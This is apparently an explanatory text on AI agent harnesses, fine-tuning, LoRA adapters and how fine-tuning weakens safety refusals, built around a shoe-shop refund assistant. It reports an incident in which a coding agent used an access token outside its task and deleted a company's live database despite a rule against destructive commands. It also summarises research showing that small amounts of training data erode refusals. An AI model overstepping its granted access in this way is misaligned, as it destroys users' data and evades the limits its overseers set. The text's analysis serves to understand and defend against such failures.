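In symbols, let cₜ be the context at step t, aₜ the model's request and oₜ the result. The model draws aₜ from the distribution p(a | cₜ; W), and then

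cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ

where ⊕ again stands for joining texts. W has no subscript because the weights stay the same throughout. Each result becomes part of the context for every later step, so a wrong result early on can mislead the model for the rest of the task. A model running in such a loop, together with its software, is an agent.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes, "The boots from order 5127 are too small. Can I have my money back?" The shop has given its assistant one tool to look up orders, one to issue refunds and one to pass the chat to a member of staff.

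The model first generates a request to look up the order. Such a request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The input here is 5127, and the software later uses the identifier to match the result to the request. The shop's software queries the order database and adds the result to the context: one pair of boots, €120, delivered 12 days ago and returned unworn to the warehouse yesterday.

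The order meets the shop's conditions, so the model generates a second request, for a refund of 12,000 cents on order 5127. The software holds every refund above €100 for approval. An employee approves this one, the payment program runs, and its confirmation enters the context. The model then writes that €120 is on its way.

Every step depended on something the shop had set up. With the same weights and the same customer, other settings could have led to other results:

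| The shop's choice | Its setting | What another setting could do |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist | Lookup, refund and handover | With no refund tool, the assistant can only explain how to ask for a refund. It might still write that it has issued one, which would be false. |
| How the tools are described | The refund tool takes amounts in cents | If the description omits the unit, the model may enter 120, and the customer gets €1.20. |
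| What permissions they carry | The refund tool works only on the logged-in customer's orders | If it accepts any order, a customer who types 5172 by mistake could trigger a refund on a stranger's order. |
| Whether a person must approve | Above €100 | With a limit of €200, nobody would check this refund. |

The first two choices affect which requests the model generates, and the other two affect what happens to a request afterward. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* makes the same distinction between the model, which returns a function call, and the developer's own code, which runs the function. The shop could apply its 30-day limit at either stage. Stating the limit in the system prompt makes a late refund unlikely, while checking it in the payment program blocks the refund whatever the model generates, provided that the delivery date in the database is right.

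### One model under different software

Engineers call the software that runs the loop a harness or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines it as three procedures. The first builds the context for each step, the second carries out the model's requests and records the results, and the third decides when to stop. Researchers measure the harness's effect by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only the harness.

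In an early estimate, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, at 33% with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites this gap of about 30 points as a precedent for later controlled tests.

One of the largest gaps since then concerns Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The test was CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper, has to get the code running and then answers questions about the results. The benchmark's creators first ran the model in their standard harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The creators checked Carlini's results and published the comparison in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

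| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists Opus 4.5's exact scores as 42.22% and 77.78%, or 19 and 35 of 45 tasks. With a third, general-purpose harness, the model scored 33%. These are single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 16 tasks. The reversal for Opus 4.1 amounts to only four tasks and is much less certain.

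The creators later raised the Claude Code score to 95% because of grading errors in nine tasks, not because of the harness. They marked eight of the model's answers as correct by hand and removed one task that nobody could reproduce any more. Since they regraded only that run, the fair comparison is 42% with 78%.

They are unsure why the harness made such a difference. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. If tuning is the reason, the developer has an advantage over other firms that build products on its model, because only the developer can tune the weights for its own software before release.

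Other tests have found gaps between harnesses ranging from a few points to several dozen. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair. Starace tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of everyday research tasks that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a harness that splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's results varied by only 4 to 6 points.

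The figures for Opus 4.7 exclude runs spoiled by a faulty connection to Anthropic's service. If those runs count as failures, its gap is 14 points, not 28. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so Starace could not separate the effect of the loop from that of the tools. The combined effect is still relevant to the shop, because a deployer chooses both. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness. Among Anthropic's models this held on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones the most capable model had the largest gap.

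### How much is due to the model

A single large gap doesn't tell a deployer whether to spend money on a better model or on better software. Wang and colleagues tried to measure both effects together. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, which made 8,025 runs. They then split the average score y of model m in harness h on run r into parts:

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

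Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model is above or below it, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The interaction, γₘₕ, is how well a particular model and harness suit each other. The remainder, ε, is variation between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues summed the squares of each part to find its share of the total variation. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%.

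For these tasks, the choice of model mattered most, while the harness and its fit with the model together accounted for about a quarter. That share depends on which models and harnesses are compared. The harness would have accounted for more if all five models had been equally good. The share also varied by task, reaching 40% for questions about long patient histories.

The interaction between model and harness is clearest in the browser tasks, such as resolving a refused insurance claim across several websites. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B completed none of them in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but 26% in Claude Code. Google's Gemma4 did about equally well in both, at 11% and 10%. Models therefore don't always do best in their developer's harness, which suggests that tuning explains at most part of the CORE-Bench results.

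*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also finds large gains from better models. In the same harness, the score on software repair rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, the developers' own harnesses scored only 2 to 4 points higher than outside ones. How much a harness improves results therefore depends partly on how poor the weaker harness is. The survey also finds that elaborate harnesses are not reliably better than simple ones.

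Wang and colleagues looked at what went wrong in the weaker combinations. On two of the four kinds of task, the harnesses differed mainly in whether a run produced an answer. Some agents, for example, ran out of time before writing one down. The share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses, while scores on questions that every harness answered usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

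The way the software presented its tools also mattered. Some harnesses save space by hiding the tools behind a search function, which the model must use to find them. In one such harness, Qwen3.6-35B completed 17% of 12 browser tasks with the search on and 50% when Wang and colleagues turned it off. They observed one possible problem in their own harness, where the model found the right tool but then called it directly by name, although the software accepted calls only through an intermediary. The software rejected such calls in 95 of 96 runs on medical calculations. The model's score on those calculations didn't change, but the model used three times as many tokens.

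Context limits also caused failures. When a long task fills the context, many harnesses have the model summarise the older steps. When Wang and colleagues turned this summarising off, Qwen3.6-35B exceeded its context limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%.

*τ-bench*, which simulates customer service, is the test closest to the shoe shop's situation, but it is also one of the smallest. Its retail tasks include conversations with a program that plays the customer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four of 15 tasks. Chance alone could move a score by about two tasks, so a shop should run its own comparison before relying on this result.

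These tests all measure ability, and safety may be less sensitive to the harness. Starace cites a study by Gringras that tested six leading models in four set-ups and found only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. Yu and colleagues, however, saw refusals drop when they turned models into agents with retrieval.

### An agent with too much access

Scores measure task failures, but an agent can also do damage while it works. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

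The agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to send Railway a single delete command, and nine seconds later the live data and the backups stored with it were gone.

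The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings from payments and emails. Railway has since recovered all the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

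The model's error is fairly clear. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the instructions in its context included a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Crane calls this reply a confession, but the model generated it after the deletion, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The command and the rules are better evidence. Crane concludes, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

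The error did so much damage because the token, which was meant for managing web addresses, gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. The agent could also choose which commands to run on Crane's computer. When an agent has such a general tool, a deployer can learn little about what it can do from its list of tools, because any password the agent can reach may let it do more.

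Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't, but Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make the choice obvious. None of the options Abdelwahab lists limits a token to one kind of operation, such as changing web addresses. But a token limited to the staging environment should still have stopped this command, because the volume held live data.

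So the same mistake could have ended in a rejected command or a deletion that Crane could undo the next day. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. The delay gives the customer time to notice a delete command, but it doesn't make an agent less likely to send one.

The shoe shop can apply the same reasoning to refunds. Let p be the probability that the model requests a wrong refund and d the most that the software will pay without approval. Over n conversations with at most one refund each, the expected loss from unapproved refunds is at most

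n × p × d

If a shop's AI assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and requests a wrong refund in one of every 500, it requests 20 wrong refunds a month. If refunds above €100 need an employee's approval, the shop can expect to lose at most €2,000 a month on those it pays without approval. A better model or a clearer prompt lowers the error rate, but the shop can only estimate that rate, and a change to the prompt or a new version of the model may raise it again. The shop sets the limit itself, but a lower limit means more refunds for employees to check, and if they have to approve hundreds a day, they may start approving them without looking.

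## How fine-tuning and adapters work

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while prompts, documents and tools change only its context. Fine-tuning can therefore affect every answer, including answers on subjects that do not appear in the fine-tuning data.

### Training on examples

The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, starts from pairs of a prompt and a desired answer. The shoe shop's software firm might take 5,000 customer questions from old chats, each with the reply that an employee gave. Let cᵢ be the i-th prompt, including any instructions and documents that come with it, and yᵢ the desired answer. The training algorithm looks for weights that make this sum as large as possible:

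L(W) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | cᵢ; W)

The probability of an answer is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The sum usually has no terms for the customers' questions, because the firm wants the model to write like the staff.

The logarithm gives most weight to tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If the model gives the employee's next token a probability of 0.01, the term is −4.6. At 0.5 it is −0.7, and at 0.9 it is −0.1. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 improves the sum by 3.9, but going from 0.5 to 0.9 improves it by only 0.6, so training mostly changes the model's predictions where the employees' replies differ from what it would have written.

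No formula gives the best weights directly, so the algorithm approaches them in small steps. It takes a batch of examples and works out, for each weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower L. Then it moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises L:

W ← W + η∇L(W)

Here ∇L(W) is the list of these slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with a learning rate of 0.00005. The algorithm went through 20,000 examples three times and updated the weights after every 16 examples, for a total of 3,750 updates.

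### The arithmetic of LoRA

Many current models have tens of billions of weights, and updating them all in full fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power and energy, according to MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026). The computer has to store each weight, its slope and the running averages that set its step size. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

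LoRA avoids most of this cost. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, it leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the algorithm trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W contains. For a square matrix with d rows and an adapter of rank r, this share is 2r/d, so for a given rank it shrinks as the matrix grows.

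When the model runs, the input to this matrix is a vector x of 4,096 numbers, and the output is

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

A reduces x to 16 numbers, and B expands them back to 4,096. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so a LoRA adapter can change all 16.8 million effective weights. But it can't change them independently, because everything it adds to the output is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B.

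Training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. BA is then zero, so the first update starts from exactly the model the developer released. Many programs also multiply BA by a constant, α/r. Thinking Machines followed the common practice of setting α to 32, which doubles BA when the rank r is 16.

*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it trained up to 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and used a third of the memory. The saving is smaller at higher ranks. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, adds 0.7 billion numbers.

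Thinking Machines tested whether such a restricted change is enough, using ranks from 1 to 512 on several Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. When a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly. In each layer, the attention matrices gather information from across the context, and other matrices then process it. Thinking Machines got clearly better results from adapting these other matrices than from adapting the attention matrices, even when the two adapters were about the same size. The 2021 paper had recommended adapting only the attention matrices.

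Two models with equal scores can still differ. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices. A model tuned with LoRA could therefore match a fully tuned one on the shop's questions but differ from it on others.

### Swapping, combining and removing adapters

Because the base weights stay frozen, one server can hold a single copy of them and many adapters. A hosting company could run the same base model for the shoe shop, a bank and a travel agency, with software choosing the adapter for each request. To remove an adapter, the software leaves out BA.

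A modifier can also calculate W + BA once and save the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model needs no extra computation when it runs, but the adapter no longer exists separately. Someone who receives only the merged file cannot tell which numbers the fine-tuning changed. If they also had the developer's original file, they could subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover the change.

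Two adapters can work at once, for instance one trained for the shop's tone and another for Dutch:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Adding two adapters' matrices may not combine their behaviours. Each adapter was trained without the other, and when both are active, every layer after the first receives input that both have altered. The shop would therefore have to test them together. Modifiers can also edit an adapter after training, as Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did to restore refusals without retraining.

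### Training on scores

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply good answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates several answers to each prompt itself, and a grader, often a program, scores them. In a simple version, the algorithm then tries to increase

Σⱼ (Rⱼ − R̄) log p(yⱼ | c; W)

where Rⱼ is the score of answer j and R̄ is the average score for that prompt. Suppose the model works out a refund four times and gets it right once, with a score of 1 for a correct amount and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer enters the sum with a factor of 0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The method therefore works best on tasks that the model already gets right some of the time.

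A score contains far less information than a written answer. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 scored answers to each. If each score carries one bit, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 LoRA adapter had 3 million numbers to store them in. In these experiments, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning.

The grader also determines what the model doesn't learn. If it checks only the amount, a rude answer with the right amount scores as well as a polite one. Developers often combine methods for this reason. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Tulu-3, an open model whose safety training data are public. It went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

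### What else a dataset teaches

The sum L(W) includes every token of every answer, not just the tokens that carry information. If the shop's employees open with "Hi there!", write two sentences and apologise a lot, the tuned model will probably do all three, whatever the customer asks.

A fine-tuned model can carry the answer format of its training data over to questions where it makes no sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four small models on five harmless datasets. One dataset had multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter, and another had yes-or-no questions. Some of the tuned models then replied with one letter or word to unrelated questions about dangerous subjects. Llama Guard, the automated judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter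 would not help anyone cause harm. A firm that checked only accuracy on the original task would have missed the problem, because accuracy was generally highest at the end of training.

A model also learns from its fine-tuning dataset when to answer and when to decline. Tulu-3's safety data cover 36 topics, including some that are not dangerous, such as incomplete requests and questions about the model's own preferences. Rager and colleagues recovered most of these topics just by probing what the finished model refused to discuss.

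A small share of unsafe training examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues deliberately mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 harmless ones. After training on this mix, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 60.6% of harmful test requests, up from 2.7%. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, although the researchers found that effect inconsistent.

The shop's old chats could cause a milder version of the same problem. If the software firm keeps only chats in which an employee resolved the issue, every training example ends with a confident answer. The model then has no example of "I'm not sure, let me pass you to a colleague", and may answer questions it should hand over.

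### Fine-tuning or retrieval for facts

A company that wants a model to know its products can train the model further on information about them (fine-tuning) or let it look that information up (retrieval). Early comparisons favoured retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia and colleagues compared the two methods on general knowledge and on news from after the models' original training, and retrieval did consistently better on both. Fine-tuning taught new facts more successfully when the training text stated each fact in many different ways.

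Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learned examples containing new facts more slowly than examples that agreed with what they had learned before fine-tuning. As the models learned the new facts, they also made more errors about old ones. One likely reason is that examples with new facts train a model to state things its weights don't support, and it then does the same on other questions.

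Facts learned in training can also be hard to use. A model tuned on the sentence "the Trailmaster boot has an Alpine sole" may fail to answer "Which boot has an Alpine sole?", even though the question is easy when the sentence is in its context. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using facts invented so that they could not have appeared in earlier training. Overall, models handled simple deductions and reversals like the boot question more flexibly when the facts were in the context. But fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning also worked better when the researchers had a model draw conclusions from the facts in context and added those conclusions to the training data.

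For the shop, maintenance matters as much as accuracy. With retrieval, an employee can correct the refund limit on a page in a minute, and the shop can show which page an answer came from. The shop would have to retrain an adapter to correct the limit, because nobody can look up which of the adapter's 131,072 numbers per matrix hold the old one. Fine-tuning, however, avoids a search that might miss the right page, and it keeps the context shorter.

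Many products combine fine-tuning with retrieval, because fine-tuning is better at teaching a way of working and retrieval is better at supplying current facts. The same formula covers both, since a training prompt cᵢ can contain retrieved documents. In *RAFT* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained models on questions accompanied by a useful document and several irrelevant ones, with answers that quoted the useful one. The models learned to find the relevant passage and ignore the rest.

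The same idea could solve the shop's problem with old chats from the year when customers had 60 days to return shoes. If the firm trains on those chats as they are, the model may learn "60 days" as a fact. If the firm adds that year's policy page to each training prompt, the model can get the number from the page, so training is more likely to teach it to copy the limit from there. It will then be more likely to answer "30 days" when the page gives a 30-day limit.

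### Retraining DeepSeek R1

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity fine-tuned the reasoning model R1 to change what it would discuss. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1's weights for anyone to download. R1 either avoided subjects that China's government considers sensitive or gave official positions on them. Perplexity called its version R1 1776, a name that symbolizes a commitment to freedom of information, according to eWeek.

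DeepSeek's own app censors answers in two ways. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers, and separate training that shaped the model itself under state rules. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights on their own computers avoids the filters but still gets the trained behaviour. A firm that wants to change that behaviour reliably has to alter the weights.

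*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* (2025) describes how Perplexity prepared its data:

1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China.
2. Perplexity built a classifier, a program that recognises text on these topics in several languages.
3. The classifier picked out 40,000 prompts with high confidence, after which Perplexity discarded any that contained personal information.
4. For each remaining prompt, the team produced a factual answer, preceded by step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style.
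5. They fine-tuned R1 on the resulting pairs.

The reasoning in the training examples may have mattered as much as the facts. Rager and colleagues found that a smaller model in the R1 family typically refused after skipping its reasoning, so examples with full reasoning would train away that pattern as well. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity said accurate, well-reasoned answers were among the hardest things to obtain, but it did not disclose where it got them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those answers are themselves slanted.

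Perplexity tested the result with more than 1,000 prompts in several languages, and human and AI judges decided whether each answer was evasive or censored. They rated every R1 1776 answer uncensored, while the original R1 had censored about 85%. Perplexity also reports in its model card, *R1 1776*, that reasoning ability remained "on par" with the original. The two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point on three of four public tests. On the fourth, AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%, a difference of about a third of one problem.

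Microsoft ran an independent check in April 2025, although it had a competing version of R1 to promote, called MAI-DS-R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, used 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages:

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples on blocked topics | 40,000 | about 350,000 |
| Added examples of safe answers and refusals | None reported | 110,000 |
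| Test prompts answered | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The original R1 answered about 45% of these prompts. When asked for the pros and cons of population control, it praised the Chinese government's policies instead of listing any. R1 1776 listed both, including the harm done by forced sterilisation. A competitor's test, using prompts Perplexity had not chosen, therefore supported Perplexity's central result.

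Microsoft also found weaknesses in R1 1776. Its judge, an AI model, rated MAI-DS-R1's answers 1.3 times as satisfactory as those of R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues attribute the gap to R1 1776's "templated responses", which were factual but sometimes beside the point. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, reports that R1 1776 had also become significantly worse at a maths test in Chinese. The four public tests in Perplexity's comparison could not have shown this decline because they are in English.

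The extra 110,000 examples changed which requests MAI-DS-R1 declined. When Hassan and colleagues asked for the full lyrics of a Billy Joel song, R1 and R1 1776 both tried to supply them, but MAI-DS-R1 declined on copyright grounds. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both derive from R1, but they treat the same request differently because the developers who modified them chose different examples.

A modifier can also remove censorship unintentionally. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so the company Bespoke Labs helped build an open reasoning dataset. In *OpenThinker is a decensored reasoning model*, Bespoke Labs reports that the models it trained on that dataset turned out to discuss censored topics.

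Rager and colleagues found the most serious problem with R1 1776 only when they tested two forms of a smaller version with 70 billion weights. The full-precision model answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the model with weights rounded to 8 bits skipped its reasoning and refused. The rounded model refused questions on ten groups of topics that the full-precision model did not refuse.

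Rager and colleagues didn't establish why, but rounding can erase small changes. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.201 to 0.203, and the rounded format stores values only in steps of 0.01, both numbers become 0.20. If enough of the fine-tuning consists of such small shifts, rounding could bring back some of the original behaviour.

Perplexity's customers were affected too. The company had evaluated the full-precision model, but one of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that its service for programmers ran the rounded version, which censored much more. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, a few weeks after it announced that the censorship was gone.

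## How fine-tuning changes behaviour it was not meant to change

Fine-tuning the shoe shop's assistant on old chats can also change how it responds to requests that never came up in them, such as for help with a crime. A fine-tuned model may refuse fewer harmful requests. It may also start giving harmful answers to harmless questions, under conditions that researchers are still working out.

### Ordinary data and refusals

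The finding that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets that many developers use to make models more helpful: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Each model went through the data once.

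The researchers then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with a 5, the most harmful rating, rose in every case:

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
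| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt.

Fine-tuning weakened safety more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, whatever the model or dataset. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama-2's safety. Customers who tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service could set only the number of passes through the data, not the learning rate or batch size, and they never received the weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary for policymakers by several of the same researchers, warns that such customers may weaken a model's safeguards without intending to.

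One remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 of them into the Alpaca dataset, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples did not lower the rate further, and it stayed well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. The researchers expected this because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more elaborate method than training on sample answers.

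### Why refusals weaken

One possible reason is that the sum used in fine-tuning, L(W), has a term for every example in the new dataset but none for the refusals that the developer trained earlier. If an update makes the shop's answers more likely but a refusal less likely, the algorithm still makes it, because losing the refusal doesn't lower the sum.

Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested remedies developed for it in other kinds of neural network. The one that worked best, Dark Experience Replay, keeps a store of harmful requests. With each request it saves the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token. During fine-tuning the algorithm then minimises

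task error + λ × average of ‖s(x) − s₀(x)‖²

Here s₀(x) stands for the saved scores on a stored request x, s(x) for the current model's scores, and λ for the importance of safety relative to the new task. The added term grows as the model's responses to the stored requests drift from the original ones. Across three tasks and three families of small models, this method preserved more refusals than ordinary fine-tuning, and the models still learned their tasks. Alssum and colleagues have in mind a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and has its own safety data, but a modifier who downloads a model often has no such data.

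Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, watched the weights while the loss was happening. They first trained one copy of a model on unsafe answers and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. Call this direction v, scaled to length 1. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured, after t steps, how far it had moved the same way:

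p(t) = (Wₜ − W₀) · v

In a run with Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, p rose steadily from zero, although nothing in the data was meant to be harmful. Movement in the direction of safety training stayed near zero. By the time p reached about 6, a safety score had fallen only from about 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The researchers take this to mean that a model stays safe after small movements but quickly becomes unsafe once it leaves a limited region. They also moved the weights along v directly, without any fine-tuning, and safety fell, which makes it more likely that the drift helped cause the loss of safety.

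*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of fine-tuning depends on both the content of the data and the change in behaviour it requires from the model.

### Eighty runs on harmless data

A firm usually picks its training settings by how well the model does the job. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that safety researchers have often picked theirs more or less arbitrarily, so their results may not describe the models that firms would use. The team's own study, at Canada's National Research Council, measured accuracy and safety together.

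They took four models with about 1 to 8 billion weights and tuned each separately on five harmless datasets: Alpaca's general instructions, school maths problems, science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no questions about short texts. They repeated this with four LoRA settings, using a rank of 16 or 64 and placing adapters on two of the attention matrices or throughout each layer, for a total of 80 runs. Each run made five passes through the data, and after every pass they tested the model on 1,840 harmful questions from four existing collections.

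Harm generally rose in the first one or two passes and then fell. By the last pass, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before, and Qwen-3-4B, which had given harmful answers to 27.0% of the questions at the start, was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended up more harmful on average. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so a firm that chose the most accurate version would often have chosen one whose safety had largely recovered. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why the models recovered.

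These results are milder than Qi's, and timing may explain part of the difference. Qi and colleagues trained for a single pass, which is about where harm peaked in the Canadian runs. When Qi's team trained for longer on Alpaca, harm did not necessarily rise further. They suspected that the overtrained models had become worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones. The Qwen3-8B run fits this explanation less well because the model's safety collapsed late in training. That run used different data and a different safety measure, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a firm can't assume that more training will repair the damage.

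### Meaningless answers and conflicting tests

The measurements overstated the harm because Llama Guard, which judged the replies, labelled many one-letter and one-word replies unsafe. In one test, a user claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked this as harmful.

The judge's errors could greatly inflate the measured harm rate. After training on multiple-choice questions, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B had a harm rate of 48.7%, nearly double the original model's. When the researchers looked at a version of this model trained on the same data, they found that most of its replies to the safety questions were incoherent single characters, which the judge had wrongly counted as harmful.

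To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how unusual a text looks to another language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

If GPT-2, the old model used to measure perplexity here, gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Higher perplexity suggests that the text makes less sense. For Qwen-3-4B, measured harm tended to rise with perplexity.

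Even when the models gave sensible answers, the measured effect of fine-tuning depended on the test. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on one set of questions and more often on another. The result also depended on whether a judge looked for harmful content or for compliance. Models complied more often than they produced harmful content, because they sometimes answered a dangerous question safely instead of refusing. For Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose over the five passes while harm fell. A software firm that ran just one of these tests for the shoe shop could honestly report that fine-tuning had made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which test it chose.

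### SafeLoRA and its price

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to repair an adapter after training. It needs no extra data. It does need the model's weights from both before and after alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. For each matrix that the adapter changes, the method has four steps:

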